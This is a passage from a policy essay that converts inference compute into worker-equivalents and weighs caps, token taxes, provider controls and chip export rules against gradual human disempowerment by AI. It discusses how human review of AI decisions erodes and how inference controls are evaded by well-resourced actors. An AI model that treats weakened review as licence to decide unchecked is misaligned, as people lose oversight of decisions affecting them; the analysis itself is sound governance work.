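Here "inference FLOP" means the number of operations the chips could perform at full speed in a given period, and utilisation is the share of that speed they reach. Multiplying the two and dividing by the FLOP per token gives the number of tokens. Dividing that by the number of tokens an AI needs to do an hour of human work gives the equivalent hours of human work.

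Take a million chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, and assume 10% utilisation. They run a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, meaning the parameters that take part in producing each token (many models use only some of theirs at a time). At 2 FLOP per active parameter, the chips produce:

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.1 / (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.8 × 10¹² tokens an hour

If an hour of human work takes 100,000 tokens, this much inference compute can do the work of 18 million people working at the same time. If it takes a million tokens, the figure is 1.8 million. Because chips also run at night, they would fill three times as many eight-hour full-time jobs, or 54 million and 5.4 million respectively. Two estimates can therefore differ threefold just because one of them doesn't adjust for the length of the workday.

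In *Compute as People*, Milkweed reaches a similar result from AI model prices and the cost of running chips. It estimates that half an hour on one H100 equals an hour of expert work, on tasks that models can already do. A million H100s would then match 2 million experts working at any moment, which is close to the lower figure above.

The FLOP per token also depends on how much text the model is working with. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a fuller formula:

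FLOP per token = 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × attention dimension × context length

The second term arises because the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. For a model with 10¹¹ parameters, 80 layers and an attention dimension of 10,000, it adds less than 1% to the compute per token after 1,000 tokens of text, but 80% after 100,000. An agent that works through long documents therefore produces fewer tokens per FLOP than a chatbot in a short conversation, although some newer designs reduce the extra compute.

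### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, applies this kind of conversion to OpenAI. It starts from an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 44%, or 480,000, were used for inference. At 5 to 30% utilisation, these chips could perform around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

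An estimate based on usage figures was similar. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, at perhaps 4,000 tokens each. Traffic through the API, which lets other companies' software use the model, might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get a median estimate of 19 trillion.

The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If AI needed the same number of tokens for a day's work, OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around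 300 million.

The median is close to the middle of the range from the software tasks. That seems sensible, since the range comes from completed work, though only one kind. The million-chip example uses the same range of tokens per hour and gives 5.4 to 54 million workers. This estimate is higher only because it assumes 43 trillion tokens a day instead of 19 trillion.

An older method divides a company's compute by that of a human brain, often put at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For OpenAI it gives about 100,000 workers, roughly a seventieth of the main estimate. (Epoch AI puts the gap at 500-fold, which doesn't match its own figures.)

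Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but less than 1% of the world's working population. The estimate measures capacity on tasks that AI can already do. A chip used to answer questions about recipes counts towards the 7 million as much as one used to process insurance claims.

### What companies publish

Without a public register of chips, anyone who wants a total has to piece it together from company statements and outside estimates. Google has given token counts at several public events:

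| Date | All Google products, trillion tokens a month | Google's API, billion tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 | – |
| May 2025 | 480 | – |
| July 2025 | 980 | – |
| October 2025 | 1,300 | 7 |
| May 2026 | 3,200 | 19 |
| October 2026 | – | 32 |

The May figures come from *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), and the monthly totals for July and October 2025 come from Google's *Q3 earnings call*. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gives the first API figure. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives the latest API figure, which was 40% higher than three months earlier.

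Tokens are a much worse proxy for how much work people have handed to AI than for how widely they are adopting it. Pichai, Google's chief executive, calls them a "great proxy" for adoption. In May 2026, Google processed about 107 trillion tokens a day. If one person's working day equals 0.8 to 8 million tokens, this matches the work of 13 to 133 million people, compared with 40,000 to 400,000 two years earlier. The work handed to Google's AI is unlikely to have grown 330-fold in that time. Much of the growth in tokens may come from features such as AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, which have 2.5 billion monthly users. "Processed" tokens can also include text that the model only reads, and an agent may read the same document many times.

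The API column is probably closer to what a government wants to know, because businesses and developers use the API to build AI into their own products. API traffic rose about 4.6-fold in a year. In May 2026, it was about 820 trillion tokens a month, or a quarter of Google's total if that total includes API traffic.

Even tokens that are clearly used for work convert poorly into numbers of workers. Token use by Google's internal developer tools rose from half a trillion a day in March 2026 to over three trillion in May. By the same conversion, the May figure equals at least 375,000 workers, more than Google employs. Either the AI needs far more tokens per hour of useful work than the conversion assumes, or it does many things that Google would never have paid a person to do.

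The problem also affects estimates for the whole world. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that global compute could support 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026, each producing 57.6 million tokens a month. Together they would produce about 390 trillion tokens a month, less than a third of what Google alone said it was processing in October 2025. The paper counts only output tokens, which explains part of the gap, but nobody can tell how much from the published figures.

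### Chips, electricity and the share for inference

A count of chips avoids some of these problems, since the number of chips doesn't rise when a model writes longer answers. If Google's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with the earlier estimate for the world's stock of AI chips, it was about 11 times larger in May 2026 than in May 2024. The remaining factor of 30 in token growth would then have to come from models that need less compute per token, better utilisation, and chips that Google moved over from other uses.

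Electricity is easier to measure than either, because power companies already meter it and a large bill is hard to hide. At the earlier figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, the 480,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate would draw about 600 megawatts before cooling, or about 5 terawatt-hours a year. But the meter usually covers everything on the site, including training and ordinary cloud computing. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. According to Pichai, Google's latest generation delivers up to twice the performance per watt of the one before, so a site could nearly double its computing by upgrading, without changing its power use.

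To estimate inference compute from chip or electricity figures, a government also needs to know what share goes to training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite reports that inference took 60% of Google's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and 65% for a Meta language model in 2022. The 44% for OpenAI in 2025 is a share of compute, not energy, so it doesn't show that inference became less important. Companies also have some freedom in how they classify their compute, because reinforcement learning mixes training with inference. Some inference compute also goes to AI research inside companies rather than to work for the rest of society.

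### What users report

Surveys instead ask people what work they have handed to AI. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five American workers now delegates tasks to AI rather than to other people. This relates more directly to the danger than any token count does, because it concerns work that a person would otherwise have done.

Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study that found higher AI use in the jobs most exposed to automation, such as data entry and bookkeeping. Workers in these jobs use AI for three times as many relevant tasks as workers in less exposed jobs, but still for only a fraction of what it could theoretically do. The researchers suggest that wider use might increase demand for some kinds of work. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the gap between possible and actual use is a good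 reason not to treat computing capacity as work already handed over.

The Anthropic Economic Index uses records instead of questionnaires. It sorts samples of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by occupational task and by whether the user hands the task over or works through it with the model. It covers only Anthropic's customers, and its records end with the conversation, so they don't show whether a person checked the answer before acting on it.

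Adoption surveys and token counts can both be accurate and still show different trends. Surveys count a worker as a user whether they delegate one email a week or nearly everything. The share of workers who use AI cannot pass 100%, so it can level off while the amount of work each of them delegates keeps growing for years. A government that relied on adoption surveys alone could miss most of the later change.

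### How well the total tracks the danger

Efficiency gains change the amount of work done per unit of compute every year. Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI* quotes Pichai as saying that Google cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% over 2025. If the whole saving came from using less compute, the same chips could do about 4.5 times as much work by the end of the year with no change in total FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks is falling even faster, 13-fold a year.

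Including efficiency gains more than halves the forecast time. OpenAI's 7 million AI workers would have to grow 500-fold to match a world workforce of about 3.5 billion. This would take 5.2 years if only the number of chips grew, at 3.3-fold a year, and 2.3 years if efficiency also improved 4.5-fold a year. These forecasts cover only capacity on tasks AI can do, and developers may use much of the efficiency gain for larger models or longer reasoning. Cheaper inference can also increase total compute use, as more efficient steam engines once increased coal use, so a government can't assume that AI has become less efficient when the total rises, or that it is doing less work when the total falls.

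A statistics office could partly solve this problem by keeping a set of tasks with known human completion times, running the most widely used models on them each year, and recording the tokens and FLOP used. Statisticians already update the basket of goods behind a price index in a similar way. The tests would have to run on customers' usual settings, because someone may use 1,000 times more inference on a hard mathematics problem than on a simpler one, as Ord points out.

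A token used on a trivial task counts as much as one used to make a decision, even after recalibration. For example, people have generated over 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models, which must have taken a good deal of compute but gave AI authority over very little.

Authority can also pass to AI with too little compute to show up in a national total. Suppose a bank lets a model decide loan applications and each decision takes 2,000 tokens. A million decisions would take 2 billion tokens, which one H100 could produce in 46 days under the assumptions of the million-chip example. Google processed that many tokens every 1.6 seconds in May 2026. A minister who followed a model's advice on every important question might use a million tokens a day, or about one worker's worth.

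Total inference compute is more relevant to some parts of the disempowerment argument than to others. If people lose influence because firms and states no longer need their labour, the volume of work AI does is the right thing to measure, and a well-calibrated total would be a rough but useful indicator of it. The total can also help check alarming claims, because AI cannot be doing most of the world's work if there aren't enough chips to do it. But it is close to useless for measuring the loss of political or legal authority, so a government that watched only the total might underestimate the risk.

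### Breakdowns that would make it useful

The total would be far more informative if governments could divide it by sector, by autonomy and by human review.

| Breakdown | What it could reveal | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Whether growth comes from entertainment and search or from banks, hospitals and ministries | AI providers and cloud companies, from billing records |
| Autonomy | How long AI works, and which actions it takes, without a person's approval | AI providers, from agent logs, and customers, from permission settings |
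| Human review | How often a person checks a result before it takes effect, and how often they change it | Mostly the organisations that use the AI |

A hypothetical insurer settles 10,000 claims a month with the help of a model. At first, an employee reads every recommendation and changes 15% of them. Two years later, employees review only 5% of claims, and the model settles the rest on its own. The insurer's inference compute may have stayed the same or even fallen over that period as the model became more efficient. The share of claims reviewed can also be misleading. If employees still approved every claim but spent five seconds on each and changed almost none, the review rate would remain 100%, and only the time spent and the number of changes would show how little they were checking.

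Sector figures would be the easiest to collect. Use is concentrated enough for a reporting duty to start with large customers. Pichai counts over 375 Google Cloud customers that each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. At 250 working days a year, a trillion tokens corresponds to 500 to 5,000 workers, so a reporting threshold of a trillion tokens a year would cover organisations whose AI use is comparable to a sizeable workforce. Billing records may not show where the AI is used, however. If a software company buys tokens and sells the finished service to hospitals, the provider's records show only the software company. Large resellers would therefore have to report their customers' sectors as well.

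Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies give governments and independent auditors standardised reports on their internal AI research. Providers could use the same channel to report total inference for outside customers, broken down by sector and by how much the AI may do without approval, so regulators would not need to read anyone's conversations. These reports would not cover open-weight models that organisations run on their own machines, so a government would also have to survey businesses directly, as statistics offices already do on staff and investment.

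For measuring authority, the most important breakdown is between AI outputs that a person reviewed and those that no one did. AI providers would struggle to collect this because they rarely know what happens to an answer after they deliver it. Bank supervisors, insurance regulators and public auditors can already demand records of individual decisions in their own fields. They could draw a random sample and check whether a person looked at each case, for how long, and with what result. A sample of 2,000 decisions would give the share reviewed by people to within about 2 percentage points, and repeating it every year would show whether that share was falling even if total compute stayed flat.

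## Caps, taxes and supervision of inference when harm builds up gradually

An auditor who samples a ministry's decisions may find that people review fewer of them each year, but finding this does not by itself slow the trend. A government that controlled inference compute could try to slow it by capping total compute, taxing its use, deciding who gets it first, restricting which models may run, or banning certain uses. Researchers proposed most of these instruments for other purposes, such as raising revenue or containing a dangerous model. In gradual disempowerment, the model may be safe and every use of it lawful, so it is unclear whether they would help.

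### A cap on total inference

A cap would limit how many FLOP a country's data centres may use for inference each year. All four large providers that Ansari examined in *Beyond Training* already have a tool for enforcing one, because they limit how much each customer can use. Anthropic, for example, allows its lowest tier of customers 50 requests a minute and its fourth tier 4,000. A government could order lower limits without anyone building new equipment. It would also have to give each provider a share of the national total, because limits per customer don't limit total use when new customers keep arriving.

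The cap would become less effective as efficiency improved. In the previous section's forecast, the number of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency 4.5-fold, so OpenAI's capacity grows 500-fold and matches the world's workforce in 2.3 years. If a cap froze the number of chips in use but efficiency kept improving at the same rate, this would take 4.1 years, a delay of less than two years. To hold the amount of work constant, the government would have to cut the cap by 78% every year.

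A cap would also first reduce the wrong uses. When inference is scarce, its price rises, and the users who gain least from it stop buying first. At GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens, having AI do an hour of human work costs $3 to $30 if it takes 100,000 to a million tokens. An employer who pays a worker $40 an hour would save money by using AI until the token price rose by a third if the work takes a million tokens, or to about 13 times its original level if it takes 100,000. People who make pictures for fun would probably stop much sooner.

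### Taxes on compute and tokens

A tax lets people use as much inference as they are willing to pay for. It can raise revenue, discourage use, or both. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood examine how governments could fund themselves if AI displaced much human labour. They explicitly leave aside taxes meant to change behaviour. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a summary for policymakers, they note that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, so the loss of revenue could be large.

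Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of token taxes, quote an upper limit from Korinek and Lockwood's model:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. With ε at 0.5, the limit falls from 46% of GDP when capital owners receive 40% of income to just under 10% when they receive 90%.

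Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, people earn less from work but still account for most consumption, so governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes. A token tax fits this stage if only final consumers pay it. In the second, AI systems absorb a growing share of the economy's resources for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood would tax compute or AI capital directly only in this second stage. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%.

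They oppose a compute tax today because it would discourage investment in data centres, and they compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* adds that the debate rests on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

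Korinek and Lockwood exempt businesses from their token tax for a good reason, since a tax on business inputs builds up at every stage of production. But someone who subscribes to a chatbot would pay the tax while a bank that replaced its loan officers with a model would not, so the tax would barely affect the process that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

A broader shift from taxing wages to taxing consumption might do more, because it would remove one reason to replace people with AI. A wage tax makes employees more expensive without changing the price of AI, while a consumption tax applies to the finished product whether people or AI made it.

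Irwin and colleagues also exempt business customers. They would add a percentage to each final customer's bill, and the cloud company that runs the model would report the tax due. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without data centres would benefit too. Because an AI company might understate its token counts, the cloud company would first try to check them from outside. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, a method borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generates its answers. Only the last method would work today, since nobody has solved the technical problems of the other two.

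Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to FLOP as a tax base because a more efficient model does the same work with fewer FLOP, so a FLOP tax would raise less from it. This argument works for a fixed fee per token, but they propose a percentage of the bill. A 10% tax on a million tokens that cost $30 raises $3. If better efficiency lets the provider cut its price to $6, the tax raises 60 cents, so revenue falls with efficiency much as it would under a FLOP tax.

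Even without the exemption, a 10% tax would discourage little automation. It would add between 30 cents and $3 to the cost of an hour's work by AI, too little to save most $40-an-hour jobs. A rate high enough to save them might lead companies to move abroad or run AI on their own machines, where Irwin and colleagues have no working method for collecting the tax. Small countries also risk retaliation, as when the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that groups of countries act together.

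Revenue from AI taxes could weaken citizens' position. Irwin and colleagues compare a government funded by AI taxes to one that is funded by oil and no longer needs its people's labour. They overstate the comparison when they write that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but it is reasonable to worry that such a government would have less incentive to look after its citizens. They want governments to pass the tax before that incentive fades, but a state could still come to depend on the money later.

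### Priorities, approved models and prohibited uses

Priority rules would decide who gets inference first in a shortage. Providers already sell faster or guaranteed service at a higher price, and a government could replace this with a public ranking, such as hospitals first and advertising last. The ranking would matter only when compute was scarce. Under a cap, for example, it would determine who gets less. However, the uses that seem to deserve priority include medicine, courts and public administration, where a loss of human control would matter most, and putting them first could speed up the handover of their decisions to AI.

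An approved-model list, which Barnett suggested for dangerous models, makes sense where one unapproved model could do great harm. In the gradual case, the models that replace officials and managers would probably be reliable, well-tested products that any regulator would approve. A list could instead exclude models above a certain level of ability. That would slow the spread of automation into harder jobs, but it would also mean giving up whatever else the better models could do.

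Monitoring for prohibited workloads has a similar difficulty. An inspector might recognise Barnett's examples, biological weapons development and AI research, from the work itself. But a request to assess a housing benefit application looks the same whether an official will weigh the answer or a computer will send it straight to the applicant. A government could ban sending answers without an official's review, but it would have to enforce the ban at the housing office.

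### What providers can already enforce

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, covers 20 ways to govern inference and uses the same four ratings as his earlier work on hardware.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Token counts per request; separate counts for reasoning and stored text; region that served a request; customer identity and request logs | Signed records of an agent's tool use; reports of capability tests; logs of sources consulted; visible reasoning | Access licences; output filters; limits on where a model runs; rate limits; permission rules for agents; isolated environments for tools; suspension of access |
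| Near-term | Classification by which parts of a model are active | Proof that a model ran in a protected part of the hardware | None |
| Requires R&D | None | Cryptographic proofs of inference; a certificate for each output | None |
| Speculative | Power and cost monitoring per request | None | None |

Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms are rated deployable, compared with a minority of the hardware mechanisms. But the rating means only that a major provider sells something the mechanism could build on. For instance, customers can already get reports of a model's test results, but no provider offers proof that the reports are genuine. The ratings rely on documentation from four companies as of May 2026. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

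Ansari then tests the mechanisms against people who try to get around them. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, none is adequate and 17 fail entirely. Someone who retrains a model can remove the restrictions built into it, although controls outside the model, such as rate limits, may remain. None of the providers' controls apply to models that people run on their own hardware.

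These weaknesses matter less in the gradual case than in most others, because a bank that automates its credit decisions usually has no reason to hide it. The greater problem is that most of the mechanisms measure or restrict the wrong thing. Permission rules for agents are a partial exception. They can require a person's approval before an agent refuses a loan or cancels a benefit, although they cannot ensure that the person considers the case first. All four providers offer a basis for such rules.

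### Who decides and who benefits

The main objection to using compute policy against gradual disempowerment is that regulators cannot tell from compute use whether people or AI systems are making the decisions. A ministry whose officials decide cases themselves would pay the same tax as one that uses the same amount of compute but whose officials only sign the letters. Regulators also cannot tell from compute use whether the savings from automation went to taxpayers, shareholders or dismissed staff. Rules on how AI is used could address these questions directly, for example by giving every applicant the right to a decision from an official who can explain it.

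Liability could also help by making an organisation answer for its model's mistakes as it would for an employee's. Ansari cites an analysis finding that the EU AI Act largely leaves open who is accountable for harm after deployment. But liability depends on somebody suffering an identifiable harm. If an AI ran a city competently for 20 years, the organisation responsible for it might never lose a lawsuit, even though the residents were no longer able to run the city themselves.

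Drug safety monitoring is one model for an institution that could look beyond single mistakes. Regulators collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale to learn how it behaves in actual use. A similar body could collect reports from citizens who could not reach a human official or get a decision changed. It would find problems that token counts cannot reveal, but only those that people notice and report.

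Defenders of compute policy can reply that such rules and institutions take years to build, and that a cap could provide some of that time. On the figures above, a freeze provides less than two years and becomes less effective throughout. Revenue seems a stronger argument, since it could pay for officials to hear appeals or for a public fund that invests in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood favour such funds because their returns grow automatically if AI transforms the economy. A fund could give citizens a share of the benefits even if they had lost their wages, but it would not restore their say in decisions.

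Rules on use therefore look like the better main defence, with taxes in support. However, a company that must keep people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't have to. A tax or cap that covered every competitor could reduce that pressure, but only if it applied to business use.

### Why delay makes restraint harder

A cap set slightly above current use would cost little in its first year, but it would be much harder to impose once hospitals, firms and ministries had reorganised themselves around cheap inference. Barnett considers widespread dependence on AI difficult to reverse. He expects the visible drawbacks of restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, and popular support for AI may grow too. Investors will also have spent heavily on the assumption that progress continues.

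Barnett gives no figures for particular institutions, but staff turnover shows how the ability to switch back can disappear. Suppose a hospital hands its appointments and discharge planning to AI, moves the 200 employees who did this work to other roles, and does not replace those who leave. If a fifth of those remaining leave each year, 66 are left after five years and 21 after ten. The hospital could cope with an order to turn the system off in the first year, but after ten years the same order would force it to cancel operations, and the politician who gave the order would be blamed.

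Taxes can deepen this dependence. A government that paid pensions from a tax on AI would cut its own revenue whenever it reduced inference, while job losses were already increasing demand for public support.

Barnett would make restraint easier to accept by letting people keep using existing models, as the MIRI agreement does. When harm builds up gradually, this compromise preserves public support by giving up much of the protection.

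Governments can act early by passing a law now that takes effect later. Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing in a token tax only once AI profits reach transformative levels. The same law could require hospitals and ministries to keep enough trained staff to work without AI for a few weeks, and to practise doing so. This would cost money every year and might never be needed, but it would preserve the option of working without AI, which neither a tax nor a cap can restore once the staff have gone.

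### The privacy cost of supervising inference

These instruments differ in how much a government must learn about its citizens. It can tax inference using only invoices and cap it using only each provider's total usage. Priority rules require it to know something about what each customer does. Detecting prohibited uses may require officials, or software acting for them, to read what people ask, including questions about their health, marriages and political views.

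Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. It is unsettled whether European or American privacy law would allow monitoring detailed enough to enforce rules. Some of the records already exist, since OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse. Giving the state access would be a much larger step, because the state can prosecute people for what it finds.

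Filtering messages would produce many false alarms. ChatGPT alone sent about 4 billion messages a day in 2025, so a filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise 4 million false alarms a day. Reviewing them at a minute each would take more than 8,000 people working full-time. A government could have another AI do the reviewing, but automating the surveillance of its citizens would add to the automation it was trying to protect them from.

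Confidential computing could reduce the exposure, because officials would learn only whether a request broke a fixed rule. Ansari rates the underlying technology as near-term, but the providers he examined do not yet offer it for ordinary requests. No law sets out how a government could require it while protecting privacy. Citizens would also have to trust that nobody would later extend the list of rules.

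Such intrusion may be justified for a narrow purpose such as detecting work on biological weapons. It is much less useful against gradual disempowerment, because private messages rarely show who made a decision in a bank or ministry. An inspector can ask the ministry, which already has a duty to explain to the public how it makes decisions.

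## Chip export controls and the number of frontier developers

A government can audit its own ministries and license its own companies. It has no such authority over developers abroad, but it can sometimes control their supply of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, officially for national security. Whether these controls also make an AI catastrophe less likely depends on how many developers they keep from the frontier and what the rest do with the extra time.

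### How the controls work

An American exporter may need a licence because of what it sells, where the product is going, who is buying it or what the buyer will do with it. For AI chips, the Commerce Department measures total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence for restricted destinations, as do some slower chips with a high performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area). Without this second limit, a buyer could get the same performance by combining many small, efficient chips.

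The list of destinations includes many countries besides China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 countries on it from October 2023, when the department wanted to stop dealers from moving chips to China through third countries. Since then, exporters have also needed a licence to supply any company with headquarters in China, wherever the chips go. Officials normally refuse a licence under a "presumption of denial", while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits.

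The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that exporters generally cannot supply without a licence. A listed company could get around this by buying through a subsidiary, so in September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended this extension for a year in November 2025, after trade talks with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Export controls are an unreliable basis for safety policy if a government gives them up in negotiations.

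Equipment controls are meant to stop China from making its own advanced chips. They rely on the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US government restrict goods made entirely abroad if American technology or software went into making them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that since December 2024 one American chip inside a foreign chipmaking machine can be enough to bring the machine under the rule, and that exporters must presume every such machine contains one.

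### From the first controls to the shelved diffusion rule

In 2022, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips (quoted in Mondaq, *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, 2022).

Most of the later rules closed gaps in earlier ones. The first rule restricted chips that both ran fast and had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set new performance limits that covered those versions too. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry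 and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aim was to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 went furthest because it applied worldwide. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 friendly nations could buy chips freely, adversaries and countries under an arms embargo could buy none, and most others could buy them under conditions. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the limit per country as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. This limit could double for governments that made security commitments. Even at the basic limit, a developer using all of a country's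 allotted chips could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The cap would therefore have limited the number of frontier developers in each country more than the number of countries that could have one.

The Trump administration shelved the diffusion rule in May 2025 without enforcing it. This left a large gap, because Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the gap to the October 2023 rule, which covered chips "for an entity" in China without saying whether rental counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

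The administration then loosened controls on direct sales too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, moved Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China. The H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The Bureau required that production for China not take factory capacity from American customers, that the buyer have adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. For most of 2026, a Chinese company could therefore apply to buy H200s for use in China and, it seemed, rent newer chips abroad without applying.

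### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came out on 16 November and took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. Officials will review applications case by case. A data centre that later starts serving such a company also needs a licence, even if its chips arrived legally.

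A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across linked sites, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Voice of America estimates that this equals about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. That is roughly the same computing power as the 750 H100s mentioned earlier, since an Nvidia Blackwell chip has more than twice the TPP of an H100.

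At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take over ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the trigger is low enough to prevent a frontier training run. The same chips could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training, estimated at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about five months. A company could also try to rent fewer chips at each of several unconnected sites, but that would suit inference and small experiments much better than one large run.

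The rule has four other important parts:

- Existing services. Data centres that already sell this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau's guidance of 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027, as Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports.
- Five countries. Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.
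- Customer checks. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers a customer that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company.
- Model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule removes the diffusion rule's control on exporting weights.

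The bureau also claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental, which surprised many of the companies involved.

The bureau does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media, because it judges that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is sensible in a rule about weapons and spying, but it covers AI that influences what hundreds of millions of people read and buy, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

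### Where China's compute comes from

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI compute and smuggling another 22%, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. If the two figures refer to the same total, the remaining 54% comes from other sources, including chips made in China and chips bought legally. The smuggling share is probably less certain, since smugglers don't publish records of their sales.

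In one prosecution that has not reached a verdict, the indictment alleges that a company bought at least $510 million worth of servers and sent them to China. It also alleges that when an American officer came to inspect the servers at a warehouse in Southeast Asia, the company showed him dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. The $510 million would have bought 17,000 H100s at $30,000 each, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three weeks. The United States had only eight officers doing such checks worldwide in 2025. It should have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress pays for them. Chips that confirm their own location would make this kind of deception harder.

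Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to separate rental from smuggling. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that it rents out compute in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that four departments and agencies, including his own, had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. The decision belonged to the Commerce Department. President Trump told reporters that there were two views, one friendlier than the other, and that both were acceptable. The strictness of export controls depends on the officials who apply them, and in this case they disagreed about a prominent suspect.

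Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative. In June 2025, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, though many were less advanced. Huawei's output has probably grown since the American estimate, but production still seems to be a constraint, because SMIC has a small share of contract chipmaking and no Chinese firm is listed among the suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

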